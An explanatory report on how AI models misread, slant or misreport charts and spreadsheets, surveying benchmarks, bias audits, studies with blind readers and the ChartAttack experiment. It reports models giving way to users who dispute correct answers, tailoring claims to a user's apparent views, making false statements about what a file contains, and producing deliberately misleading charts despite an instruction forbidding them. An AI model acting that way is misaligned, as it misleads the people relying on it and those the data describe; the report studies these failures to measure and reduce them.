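A model can read exact values from a spreadsheet's cells without interpreting an image, but its answers are still often unusable. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on 70 workplace requests, each about a complete workbook or data file. An answer passed only if it met every item on an expert's checklist, which averaged about 11 items. On 30 September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate, at 38.3 per cent of attempts, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3 per cent. The median was 19.3 per cent.

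Strict marking partly explains this, because small error rates add up over 11 items, as they do over several chart readings. The professionals who wrote the tasks also based them on work that models had already failed at, so the scores, like Chartography's, probably understate how well models handle ordinary requests.

The researchers examined four failures in detail. In all four, the model had missed evidence in the file, but the consequences differed:

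| Task | What the model did | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cabinet for auxiliary power | Gemini 3.8 Flash named the wrong cabinet, because only a pasted diagram labelled the right one | Wrong label |
| List codes for housebound patients and for arthritis | GPT-6 Astra gave three of the eight housebound codes, all with correct values, and did not mention that one form had no arthritis field | Incomplete answer |
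| List tenancies with discounts ending or usable break clauses | Muse Spark 1.3 gave the six with discounts ending and left out three that qualified only through a break clause | Incomplete answer |
| Decide which products are ready | GPT-6 Astra recommended both, although another tab showed that only one had clearance | Unsupported conclusion |

The product recommendation is the clearest interpretation error. Both products looked equally ready on the main status sheet, and GPT-6 Astra drew a conclusion from that sheet that the workbook as a whole did not support. It also said the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification, although another tab did. This false claim could discourage a reviewer from looking for that information.

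The incomplete lists are closer to accidental cherry-picking. Every item in them was correct, so checking them one by one would reveal no mistakes, but a reader would still wrongly believe that only six tenancies needed attention when nine did. To catch this, a reviewer has to search the file for what the answer left out.

Four failures are too few to show how common each type is. The task descriptions give a better idea of how much interpretation the work involves. Fifty of the 70 tasks required applying rules or conditions, such as notice periods, and 14 required recognising that the request contained a wrong figure or could not be fully answered from the file. Garre and colleagues report only overall scores, so it is unclear whether models did worse on these tasks than on the others.

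### When the question suggests the answer

A user's question can also push a model towards a slanted interpretation. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the evidence. With charts, a model can do this without misstating any number. If one user asks why the town's unemployment has fallen so sharply, the model can start its comparison from the 9 per cent of 2021, and if another asks why unemployment has barely improved, it can start from the 6 per cent of 2019. Both users would get accurate figures that seem to confirm what they already thought.

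Some of the best recent evidence on sycophancy concerns climate facts rather than charts. On 16 November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report that included a test of 15 models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026), the researchers first got correct answers from the models, then repeatedly disputed those answers. Every model eventually accepted a false statement from the user, though not necessarily on every question.

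This does not show how often a single leading question would change a chart summary. A chart might make a model harder to sway, because the model can check the user's claim against the image, but GPT-5 usually answered incorrectly in Wang and colleagues' test when a question contradicted the chart. The choice of a starting year also often has no single right answer, so a model may be more likely to follow the user on that than on an established fact.

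A chatbot may mislead a user who hasn't asked a leading question. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) describes an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, in which chatbots' answers about climate varied widely with the information they had about the user. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok gave climate denial content to a test user who appeared hostile to science.

A fairly simple, direct test for charts would be to show a model the same chart with a neutral question, a hopeful one and a gloomy one, then compare the time windows, causes and cautions in its answers. Checking only the numbers would miss most of the effect of the question's tone. Users can run a small version of this test by asking the model for the best case against the interpretation it just gave.

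## Does the same chart get a different story for different countries or groups?

Models often describe the same chart differently depending on the country or group it is said to represent, at least when they have to give an opinion. The clearest evidence comes from small models released in 2024, some of which judged the same chart more favourably when the prompt named a rich country. Newer models also give different answers for different groups, but it is harder to tell how much of the difference is due to the group.

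### How a counterfactual audit works

To test for country bias, Mahbub and colleagues asked six models to summarize and give an opinion on 100 charts without country names, naming a different country in the prompt each time. They narrowed a collection of 12,441 charts to those whose captions mentioned a single country, then chose 25 that showed an improvement, 25 a decline, 25 little change and 25 frequent ups and downs.

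The study used 20 high-income, 20 middle-income and 20 low-income countries and collected 36,000 answers. Two other models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, rated the opinion in each answer from 1 (extremely negative) to 10 (extremely positive).

Finally, the researchers compared the ratings for all 1,770 possible pairs of countries (60 × 59 / 2). They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which measures how consistently one country gets higher ratings than another for the same charts. Suppose Switzerland gets 8, 7, 9 and 4 for four charts, and South Sudan gets 5, 6, 4 and 6. The differences are +3, +1, +5 and −2. Ranking them from smallest to largest, ignoring the signs, gives them ranks 3, 1, 4 and 2. The ranks in Switzerland's favour add up to 8 and those in South Sudan's favour to 2. If the names made no difference, the two sums should be about equal. Four charts are too few to tell, but an equally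 lopsided result over 100 charts would be very unlikely by chance.

The researchers counted a pair as significantly different if chance alone would produce such a gap less than 5 per cent of the time. The last column of this table shows the results after they added a sentence to the prompt to reduce the bias:

| Model | Pairs that differed | Share of pairs | Significant gaps between income groups | Share with added sentence |
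|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 788 | 44.5% | All three | 24.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 505 | 28.5% | High–low, middle–low | 37.2% |
| Phi-3.5 | 500 | 28.2% | All three | 20.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 469 | 26.5% | High–low, high–middle | 20.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 285 | 16.1% | None | 13.2% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 259 | 14.6% | None | 20.6% |

High-income countries tended to get higher ratings. For GPT-4o-mini, the widest gap was between Switzerland and South Sudan, and its answers about South Sudan used phrases such as "ongoing crisis". The gap between rich and poor countries appeared in all four kinds of trend, but was smallest for charts showing a decline, perhaps because there is little to praise in a bad trend.

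The answers about Australia and South Sudan came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose answers showed no significant gap between income groups, so they illustrate slant rather than how that model usually answered.

### Could chance explain the results?

With 1,770 comparisons and a 5 per cent threshold, about 89 pairs would differ significantly even if the country names had no effect. Mahbub and colleagues don't report correcting for this. All six models exceeded 89, but chance could account for about a third of Qwen2-VL's 259 significant pairs and only about a ninth of GPT-4o-mini's 788.

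The figure of 89 is also only an average. Each country appears in 59 pairs, so if one country got unusually low ratings by luck, that could produce dozens of significant pairs. A better check would be to shuffle the country labels within each chart many times and count the significant pairs each time. This would show how often chance alone produces 259 or more. The data are public, so anyone could run this check.

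The income-group results are better supported. They involve only 18 tests, three for each model, and every significant result would survive a strict correction for that number. But the evidence is probably weaker than the tests suggest, because each chart contributes 20 ratings to each group and these are not independent. The published statistics are also inconsistent. For one comparison, the table gives a test statistic that would be overwhelming evidence of a difference, but also a 72 per cent probability of getting such a result by chance, so one of the two must be wrong or mislabelled.

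Even if the gaps are real, their size is unclear because the paper doesn't give average ratings for the income groups. A model that rated poor countries slightly lower on nearly every chart could produce a highly significant result.

### Did the test create the slant?

Mahbub and colleagues asked the models for "a clearly positive or negative opinion" and a "polarized perspective", which may have exaggerated the differences. If a chart shows little change, a model could reasonably call the situation neither good nor bad. If it has to choose, a slight leaning can turn a middling rating into a 3 for one country and an 8 for another. The researchers argue that users often ask for a judgment, and that repeated follow-up questions can push even a neutral model into taking sides. That is plausible, but someone who only asks what a chart shows would probably see smaller differences.

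The ratings seem to be a good measure of tone. The two judge models agreed closely, and three graduate students' ratings of 150 answers had a correlation of 0.97 with the judge's. But a correlation can stay high even if a judge rates every answer about poor countries a point too low. Hiding the country names before rating the answers would have ruled this out.

All six models are also obsolete, and all were small or inexpensive versions. The results are good evidence that this kind of bias can occur, but not that a current model has it.

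### When a different tone is justified

A good analyst would also take the country into account. High youth unemployment, for example, is arguably more serious in a country where people without jobs get no benefits. Some pairings of chart and country in the audit were also implausible. One published example shows the number of public charities growing from about 600,000 to over a million. Since every chart was paired with every country, the models presumably also received it as a chart of Tuvalu, which has only about 10,000 people. A strange answer to that prompt would not necessarily be a sign of bias.

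However, context cannot change the direction of a line. In the published version of the paper, the Australia and South Sudan chart is about youth unemployment. Mahbub and colleagues quote Gemini 1.5 Flash describing "a significant decline" for Australia, but saying that South Sudan's rate "remains consistently high" and calling the trend "alarming". Gemini could reasonably have called South Sudan's level alarming and explained why, but the trend was downward, so calling it alarming was an interpretation error. The Australian answer may also be wrong, since the fall was gradual and "significant" could overstate it. The audit shows that the answers differ, but not which one is less accurate.

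In other cases, the context would better support the opposite judgment. GPT-4o-mini treated a falling birth rate as good for the Netherlands and bad for Chad, although the Netherlands has an ageing population and Chad has a very young one.

One way to deal with the objection would be to rate the summary and the opinion separately. The summary should stay the same whatever the country, while the opinion could change if the model gave a relevant reason. Mahbub and colleagues rated only the opinion, where context matters most, but in some of their examples the summaries also differed. Qwen2-VL summarized the same chart of national debt by describing the falling stretch when the country was Belgium and the rising stretch when it was Somalia.

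Names may matter less when a question has a definite answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on questions about probability, using either people's names from seven nationalities or the letters X and Y. For 23 of the models, accuracy with each nationality's names was within 4.7 points of accuracy with the letters. These were text questions, but the result suggests that a country's name would affect a judgment about a chart more than a value read from it.

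### Why a positive sentence is a poor remedy

To reduce the bias, Mahbub and colleagues added the sentence saying the country was working very hard to improve matters. They borrowed the idea from earlier research, in which positive words such as "hopeful" helped steer a model away from biased answers about religious groups. With the added sentence, the share of country pairs that differed fell for four of the six models, with the largest drop, about 20 percentage points, for GPT-4o-mini. The share rose for Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen2-VL, and for all six models it stayed well above the 5 per cent expected by chance.

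A smaller gap between countries doesn't mean the answers are more accurate. In one example, the rating of GPT-4o-mini's answer about Afghanistan rose from 3 to 9, although the chart showed little change. The second answer was arguably a less fair description than the first. If the sentence pushes most ratings towards the top of the scale, the gaps will also shrink because the ratings have less room to differ.

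### Race, religion and other attributes

*Same Chart, Different Story* (Rahman, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit by partly the same team, covers more attributes and somewhat newer models. It gave 12 models 820 charts that didn't show which group the data described. The prompt described the chart as being about a particular group, such as White people, Black people, citizens or immigrants, and, as before, required a polarized opinion.

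Instead of rating tone, the researchers measured how much the two answers differed in meaning. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its content, after removing the group names, and calculated the distance between the two lists. A distance of 0 means that the answers are practically the same. After reading 200 pairs of answers, the researchers judged that distances above 0.10 usually reflected a real change in content, tone or framing. These are the shares of pairs above that threshold for the four commercial models, which newer versions have since replaced:

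| Model | Race | Income | Age | Gender | Religion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 73% | 57% | 64% | 85% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 86% | 67% | 67% | 95% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 87% | 21% | 24% | 93% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 10% | 56% | 59% | 87% | 84% |

Some of these differences probably have nothing to do with the groups, because a model can word its answer differently each time it gets the same prompt. Rahman and colleagues don't report how far apart two such answers would be. GPT-5's average distance was between 0.18 and 0.22 for all six attributes, which could just mean that its wording varies a lot.

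Claude Sonnet 4's results are harder to explain by random variation. Its average distance was only 0.02 for race but 0.25 for religion, and large random variation should have raised the figure for race too. Swapping "Christian" and "Muslim" therefore seems to have affected its answers, although the distance does not show which group got the better description.

In a separate test that gives some information about direction, the models described a chart and then chose which of two groups it was more likely to represent. GPT-5 chose "low-income" for 88 per cent of charts with a bad trend and 56 per cent of those with a good one. GPT-4o's figures were similar. Gemini 3 Flash did the opposite, choosing it for 40 per cent of the bad trends and 77 per cent of the good ones. Claude Sonnet 4 showed little difference between good and bad trends.

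Rahman and colleagues call these choices hallucinations, because the charts contain no information about groups and the models almost never declined to choose. But the published prompt offers only the two groups, although the paper says models had the option to decline. And if a model has to guess, linking a bad economic trend with people on low incomes is not obviously unfair. Still, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash showed opposite patterns, so an auditor can't assume every model leans the same way.

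The researchers also tested a more elaborate remedy that hides the group's name while a model extracts the facts from the chart, then has the model write both versions from those facts. A program compares the two versions and sends them back for rewriting if they differ too much. For race, this cut the share of Gemini 3 Flash's pairs above the threshold from 85 to 3 per cent. Without the rewriting step, the share was 33 per cent, so the other steps accounted for most of the reduction.

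This is better than adding praise because it doesn't push the tone in one direction. But the instructions tell the model to keep the wording of the two versions as similar as possible, which partly guarantees a smaller distance between them. Rahman and colleagues did not measure whether the answers became more accurate. If the model misreads the chart in the first step, both versions will contain the same mistake.

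### Is it the group or just the wording?

Any change to a prompt, even one that preserves its meaning, can change a model's answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed this with 919 medical questions in *Compared to What?*. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 per cent of the time when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1 per cent of the time when they paraphrased one sentence. The model was about as sensitive to harmless rewording as to the change of gender, so the 14.9 per cent figure alone does not show gender bias.

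They then repeated an earlier medical audit with two other models and compared each change with a paraphrase that altered about as many words. Only five of 120 tests still showed a significant effect, and none of the five involved gender.

The stricter comparison can still detect bias. In another experiment, models read professional biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender from male to female consistently moved the models towards "nurse", but usually not enough to change their answer.

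Auditors can remove some of the random variation in other ways. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) compares answers generated with the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) turns off random sampling. Neither step removes a model's sensitivity to wording. In Yang and colleagues' repeated audit, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than random sampling would produce, but 12 of those 14 were no longer significant when compared with the change caused by a paraphrase.

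Some audits also introduce unintended differences between prompts. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 9,450 prompts from a set designed to vary race, gender and age. In 91 per cent of the groups of prompts that should have differed only by race, the wording also differed in other ways.

This criticism affects the two chart audits differently. The distance that Rahman and colleagues measured increases with any change in an answer, so it cannot separate bias from sensitivity to wording without a comparison of this kind. Mahbub and colleagues measured whether the tone became more positive or more negative. Harmless changes in wording should shift the tone in both directions, and a quirk in how a model handles one country's name should largely average out over a group of 20. Their income-group results are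 therefore more convincing than the comparisons of individual countries.

### Changing the language or the user

An audit can also change a chart's language while keeping its subject the same. *MInfoVisQA* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) translated 128 questions about charts and tables, along with the text in the images, into 24 languages and tested 25 models. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall accuracy, but it answered 12 fewer questions correctly in Telugu, a language spoken in southern India, than in English (77.3 against 86.7 per cent). GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell much further, from 79.7 per cent in English to 53.1 per cent in Telugu.

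A model can have a good average score and still do much worse in some languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 both averaged about 80.4 per cent across the languages, but the gap between their best and worst languages was 7.8 points for Gemini and 20.3 for Kimi. All 25 models also did worse when the question stayed in English and only the text in the image changed language. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered "Winter" from an English chart but answered "Autumn" from a Japanese version of the same data. Poor translations or badly displayed text could explain some of the lower scores, although reviewers checked every version.

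The chart audits of tone used only English prompts, so it is unclear whether their results hold in other languages. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models generally treated Western industrialised countries favourably, with much the same pattern in English, Russian and Chinese. But in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), models leaned more towards men when they generated media in local languages than when they answered direct questions about gender. This shift appeared smaller when the prompts were in English and only named the country.

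A test could also vary the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used simulated users who held different views on abortion and asked about gun control. On a scale from 0 (free access to guns) to 10 (strict control), Grok's answers averaged 3.1 for strongly anti-abortion users and between 4.5 and 5.3 for everyone else. The other systems showed little or no such pattern. The same method could test whether an AI system summarizes a chart of crime or immigration differently depending on the user's politics.

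### What an audit misses

The audit detects only differences between groups, so a model that reads an unemployment rate of 5 per cent as 7 per cent for all 60 countries will pass.

An audit that keeps the chart the same and changes only the country or group named in the prompt can also miss unequal errors. *Assessing Y-Axis Influence* (2026) found that models' accuracy in extracting tables from charts depended on features of the vertical axis, including how many digits its labels had. Amounts in Indonesian rupiah usually have more digits than amounts in dollars, so a model might misread real Indonesian charts more often.

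It will also miss any attribute that the auditor did not think to vary. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, fully automated this search for decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. One model read a small sample of applications and suggested attributes that might affect the outcome. The system then created versions of the applications with and without each attribute, and tightened the significance threshold to allow for the number of attributes tested. It found some expected effects, such as gender and race, and less obvious ones, such as Spanish fluency and formal writing.

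A model's explanation may not reveal the bias. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, without mentioning religion as a reason in either case. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the rejected application and a manageable one in the other. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. A chart summary could hide bias in the same way if the model gave the same correct figure different weight for different groups.

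An audit result applies only to the model and prompt tested. A developer may update the model at any time, and even a small change to the prompt can change the result. A sentence that Mahbub and colleagues added to the prompt to reduce bias instead raised the share of country pairs that differed for Claude 3 Haiku from 28.5 to 37.2 per cent.

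## How do misreadings reach people, and whom do they harm?

A misreading is hardest to correct when the people who receive it cannot see the chart. Blind readers are nearly always in this position, and researchers have recorded faulty descriptions of scientific figures misleading them. For patients, investors and engineers, much of the evidence comes from tests in which nobody acted on the answer, so those tests show only that harm is plausible.

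### Who still has the chart?

Suppose a model summarizes the library chart and writes that Riverside's visits "collapsed", when they fell by about 11 per cent. Whether anyone corrects the word depends partly on how the summary reaches readers.

| Route | Where the chart is | Who could check the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answer | In the same conversation | The user who uploaded it |
| Search summary | Behind a link, if the summary cites its source | A reader who opens the link |
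| Automated report | In the report, or only in the source file | Staff, before they send it out |
| News copy | In the original publication, unless the outlet reprints it | The reporter or an editor |
| Description for a blind reader | On the page, but out of the reader's reach | The chart's author or a sighted helper |

Chatbot users are in the best position to check, but the participants in Lee and colleagues' study rarely did.

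An AI search summary puts more steps between the reader and the chart. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a field experiment that The Washington Post ran on its own site in late 2024. Of 37,561 readers who used the site's search, 10,922 saw an AI answer above the usual results, citing up to five articles. The experiment was not about charts, but if such an answer misquoted one, a reader would have to open the right article and find the chart to check it. The same error could also reach everyone who ran that search, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually starts with one user.

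In automated reports, one model's output may become another's input, and small errors can build up. Elavsky and Bearfield (2025), in *Playing telephone with generative models*, showed this with a chart comparing wage theft by employers with robbery, burglary and other kinds of theft. They had a model describe the chart, asked a fresh copy of the model to draw a new chart from the description, and repeated both steps. The original values were 5.3, 4.1, 3.8, 0.34 and "more than 19". Claude Sonnet 4 ended up with 5.5, 4.5, 4, 0.5 and 19, so the smallest value grew by almost half. GPT-4o turned "more than 19" into 19.1.

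This demonstration used one chart and models that have since been replaced, so it does not show how often values drift. Someone who receives only the final version sees plausible round numbers and has no reason to doubt them. An organisation could avoid this kind of drift by passing the data table along with the text.

A reporter can compare a sentence in news copy with its source, but most readers see only what the outlet prints. Rewriting adds another risk, because models often change how certain a finding sounds, as Belem and colleagues found.

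### Blind and low-vision readers

Blind people often depend on alt text, a short description attached to an image for screen-reading software to read aloud. *Querying Multimodal Scientific Papers with AI* (Chheda-Kothary, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 20,000 scientific papers in which only 8.5 per cent had alt text. A vision-language model can describe the other figures on request, and although its description may be wrong, blind readers often have no other.

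Elavsky and Bearfield call the result "compelled reliance". Suppose nine out of ten descriptions are correct. A listener who rejects them all loses nine correct descriptions to avoid one wrong one, so trusting the model is better. But the listener then trusts the wrong description as much as the others. Elavsky and Bearfield argue that the system creates this problem by giving people no way to check the descriptions, and that a sighted person who receives only the text is in much the same position.

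It is hard to say exactly how often the descriptions are wrong. In *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, Eliza and Rahman (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout write 1,224 descriptions of 102 charts. The models labelled each claim as direct (supported by the input), derived from the input, or speculative. For the 76 charts with machine-readable data, a program checked whether each number in the direct claims was within 0.5 of a value in the data or within 2 per cent, whichever margin was larger. It found a match for 77.5 per cent of the 4,210 numbers. The match rate was about 79 to 80 per cent for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and 71 per cent for Llama.

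Some of the other 22.5 per cent were not errors. If a model correctly subtracted one value from another but labelled the result as direct, the program could count it as unmatched. The program could also miss real errors, because it accepted any number that appeared in the data, even if the model had attached it to the wrong country. A margin of 0.5 is also very wide for a chart whose values are all below 1.

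Eliza and Rahman asked the models for a section on each chart's real-world significance, and the models labelled 73.9 per cent of the claims in it as speculative. A sighted reader can check the claims against the chart, but a blind reader hears the speculative ones in the same synthetic voice as the figures, so keeping the labels in the description would help.

Errors also occur in everyday use. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind or low-vision people an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks. The app's first descriptions of their photographs were usually accurate, but 22.2 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong, and 34.6 per cent for questions about text and graphics. Some errors were subtle but potentially dangerous, such as confusing a 100 mg dose of medicine with 200 mg.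 Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness 3.76 out of 5 on average.

These were mostly photographs of everyday things, and GPT-4o is now obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current models misread charts. But a wrong dose and a wrong chart value are both hard to notice because each is a plausible number in a fluent sentence.

In a study of scientific figures by Chheda-Kothary and colleagues, five blind or low-vision scientists and five sighted ones asked the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which at the time used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, about papers in their own fields. Questions about figures and tables made up 49 per cent of the blind and low-vision group's questions and 29 per cent of the sighted group's.

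Many of the answers were too vague to use. A blind computer scientist could not tell whether one figure was a line chart or a bar chart because ChatGPT or Gemini had called it a "line/bar chart". A marine geologist could not judge trends because the description omitted the axis ranges. In another case, the description covered only some of a figure's panels, and the computer scientist concluded that the figure had fewer parts than it did, even though every statement in the description could have been true.

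### How blind readers notice errors

One participant, a science education researcher, once asked an AI system where a graph peaked. It answered about 10 degrees. When she said that didn't sound right, it changed its answer to 15, then went back to 10. She caught the problem because she knew roughly what to expect, so she would probably have missed a wrong answer that fitted her expectations.

When a sighted materials scientist in the study suspected a mistake about a test setup, he looked at the figures in the paper. Checking was harder for the blind and low-vision participants, who turned to the captions and surrounding text, which may not include the value in question. Some asked sighted colleagues, and the marine geologist asked her husband because he was also a scientist. She found that staff at a disability office could describe a figure without knowing which details mattered.

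Alharbi and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people about how they check visual AI tools in general. The participants tried the tools on familiar things first, used their other senses, asked sighted people and switched between apps. Other senses can help identify a tin of soup but not check a chart on a screen.

Comparing different models' answers is easier with charts. *Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics* (2026) recommends doing this and asking colleagues, because AI descriptions are not yet reliable enough to stand alone as scientific captions. How well the comparison works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If two models each misread 20 per cent of values independently, both will be wrong on only 4 per cent, and their wrong answers will often differ. If they share the same weakness, they could give the same wrong answer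 for up to 20 per cent of values. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a model and the data table.

Users may also blame themselves for a model's mistake. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants often blamed minor errors on their own lighting or camera work. People who upload a chart have less reason to blame those, but they can still blame their wording. One participant in *Touching or Chatting* (He, McCracken and colleagues, 2026) said that a badly asked question would not get a coherent answer. That may be true, but a user who always assumes it will not suspect the model.

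An assistant that only answers questions cannot correct a misunderstanding that the user never mentions. In a study by He and colleagues, 12 blind or low-vision people had access to a chart assistant based on GPT-5.2, which could consult both the image and the data. Nine of them asked it nothing while learning at least one of the two chart types. Most of the nine said the written instructions were clear enough, but their later answers about the charts weren't always right. Another participant found one chart difficult but did not know what to ask.

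Participants still rated the assistant's help in exploring new data at 4.75 out of 5. Eleven of the 12 preferred to have a 3D-printed chart to touch as well. The printed chart did not improve their scores on questions about the charts, but the sample was small. A touchable chart also gives a blind reader something to compare with the model's description, but one of the scientists in Chheda-Kothary and colleagues' study said that making a tactile image takes at least two to three hours, so few people could do it for every figure they read.

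People who can see a chart or map may still misread it. In *GeoVisA11y* (2026), six screen-reader users and six sighted people tested a question-answering system for maps. The screen-reader users tended to trust its descriptions more, but how large a region looked on the map seemed to sway the sighted users' judgments.

### Do faulty summaries change what the public believes?

A reader may ignore a faulty summary, spot the mistake or have believed the same thing already. To measure the effect on beliefs, researchers would have to show some people a faulty AI summary of a chart and others a correct one, then compare what the two groups believe. Each of the closest studies lacks part of this design.

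According to *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (2026), slanted chart titles can bias readers' judgments even when the chart itself is correct. An AI summary could well have a similar effect because, like a title, it is a short text that guides what people take from a chart. The effect may be larger if readers never see the chart.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) measured people's beliefs before and after they read an AI answer. In a fact-checking task, their beliefs became stronger. But the AI always gave correct evidence in this task, so the result shows that people respond to AI answers, not that wrong answers mislead them.

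Other experiments include wrong answers but not charts. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants' final answers matched it in nine of them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed participants a model's two leading answers. They adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when the model was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong, so they had only a limited ability to tell the difference. Some participants might have chosen the same wrong answer without any help.

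Some evidence also suggests that people do not always absorb a faulty chart interpretation. In Lee and colleagues' study, none of the false findings that participants wrote down came from ChatGPT's misinterpretations. Faulty summaries probably mislead some readers, but these studies give no good estimate of how many. The risk may be greatest for people who have trouble reading charts. As *The Perils of Chart Deception* points out, they may rely on a model to interpret a chart and are less able to check its answer.

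Reports of other chatbot errors don't help much with this question. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, spent five months in 2026 asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was investigating, and identified 39 major errors. For example, several models said a fake picture of a damaged aeroplane window was real, and others placed footage of a fire in the wrong country. The errors it lists concern images, videos and written claims rather than charts. Full Fact's own staff asked the questions, so the errors also don't show that anyone believed the answers. Google objected that the test used out-of-date Gemini models through a channel for developers.

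### Patients, investors, engineers and officials

Documenting harm in professional use requires showing that a model misread the data, that a person relied on the reading, and that a worse outcome followed. Benchmarks establish only the first. For example, the model that gave a width 14 feet too large for the rock apron was answering a test question from Garre and colleagues, and nobody used its answer to build one.

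The direction of an error also matters. A rock apron that is too wide would use more rock than necessary, while one that is too narrow could let the water wash away the soil. A benchmark counts both answers as wrong, so the error rate alone does not show how dangerous the errors are.

Professionals ask chatbots practical questions of this kind. The materials scientist in Chheda-Kothary and colleagues' study asked how much a seal would leak for a given shaft diameter and pressure. He would lose trust in a tool over a single missed fact, because he could not check everything. This attitude protects him only after he notices an error.

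The confused medicine doses are closer to real patient harm than any benchmark result, because people got those answers while using the app in daily life. The errors involved printed text rather than charts, however, and no injury was documented. A paraphrase that turns a possible diagnosis into a definite one, as Qwen3 8B's did, could also mislead a doctor. The harm would depend on whether the doctor read the original report before starting treatment.

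A property investor who relied on an incomplete list of tenancies like Muse Spark 1.3's could miss the chance to renegotiate a lease and lose money. The investor might not connect the loss to the model, because everything on the list was correct. This kind of harm would be hard to document even if it were common.

When an official relies on a misreading, most of the harm may fall on other people. Suppose a ministry official reads in a summary that a district's unemployment fell from 9 to 5 per cent, when it fell only to 7. The ministry might move job-training money elsewhere, and the residents who lost their training places would have no reason to suspect a misread chart.

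### The people described by the data

A summary may harm the people a chart describes even if they never see it. The wage theft chart labeled the losses "more than 19" because the exact amount was unknown. When the models changed this to 19 or 19.1, they made the losses look more precisely known, and possibly smaller, than the evidence allowed. Elavsky had made the chart partly to draw attention to how little data exists on wage theft, so the missing "more than" was central to its point.

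In Mahbub and colleagues' audit, some models gave gloomier opinions for low-income countries. If an investor or aid agency relied on opinions like these, people across those countries could lose money or support, though any effect on decisions is still hypothetical.

These people also have few ways to object. The user who requested the summary can ask a follow-up question, and a reader can write to the publisher, but the people described may not know the summary exists. Elavsky and Bearfield write that responsibility becomes unclear when a model writes a description, because the developer, the company that built the app and the person who used it can each blame the others.

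### ChartAttack and deliberate use

*ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can make misleading charts on purpose. The charts had to keep the true data, so that a careful reader could still find the right answer. Two older open models that specialise in writing code, Qwen-Coder 14B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B, made the charts.

The researchers did not measure how often the models refused. They do report an "effective success rate", which counts only outputs with a technically valid distortion. They measured it with and without an added instruction that forbade misleading designs:

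| Model | Chart type | Success rate | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Coder 14B | Line | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Qwen-Coder 14B | Vertical bar | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Horizontal bar | 72.7% | 72.7% |

The failures could be badly formed output rather than refusals, so these figures are not quite compliance rates. They also don't show whether ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude would agree to make such charts, because the researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only to read charts. But even if the large commercial systems refused, a determined user could run an open model on their own hardware, where its developer cannot monitor or block requests.

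Nineteen models then answered questions about the charts. On charts like those used to develop the system, their accuracy was 17.2 percentage points lower for the misleading versions than for the correct ones. On two other collections, it was 11.9 points lower. Some of the models that were best at reading charts lost the most accuracy, partly because they had more correct answers to lose.

The system also predicted the false answer that each chart was meant to produce. In the main collection, 11.2 per cent of correct answers changed to the predicted false answer, and these changes made up about 30 per cent of the new errors. The charts were therefore more effective at causing errors in general than at producing a particular false answer.

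Misleading charts also made people less accurate. The researchers divided 48 participants into two equal groups, which performed similarly on a first set of correct charts. On a second set of 30 charts, the group that saw correct versions answered 88.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 71.9 per cent for the group that saw misleading versions, a difference of about five wrong answers per person. The share of correct answers was therefore about a fifth lower, although the paper also describes the effect as 73 per cent lower odds of a correct answer, which sounds much larger.

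These effects are probably larger than they would be for charts in general, because Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues selected distortions that had already misled AI models. They applied scripted distortions to a large pool of charts and kept only the cases, about 18 per cent, in which most of three models answered correctly before the distortion and wrongly after it. Across the full pool, the distortions lowered accuracy by 10.4 points. The participants saw the charts without an article, a source or any other context, which could have made them more or less suspicious.

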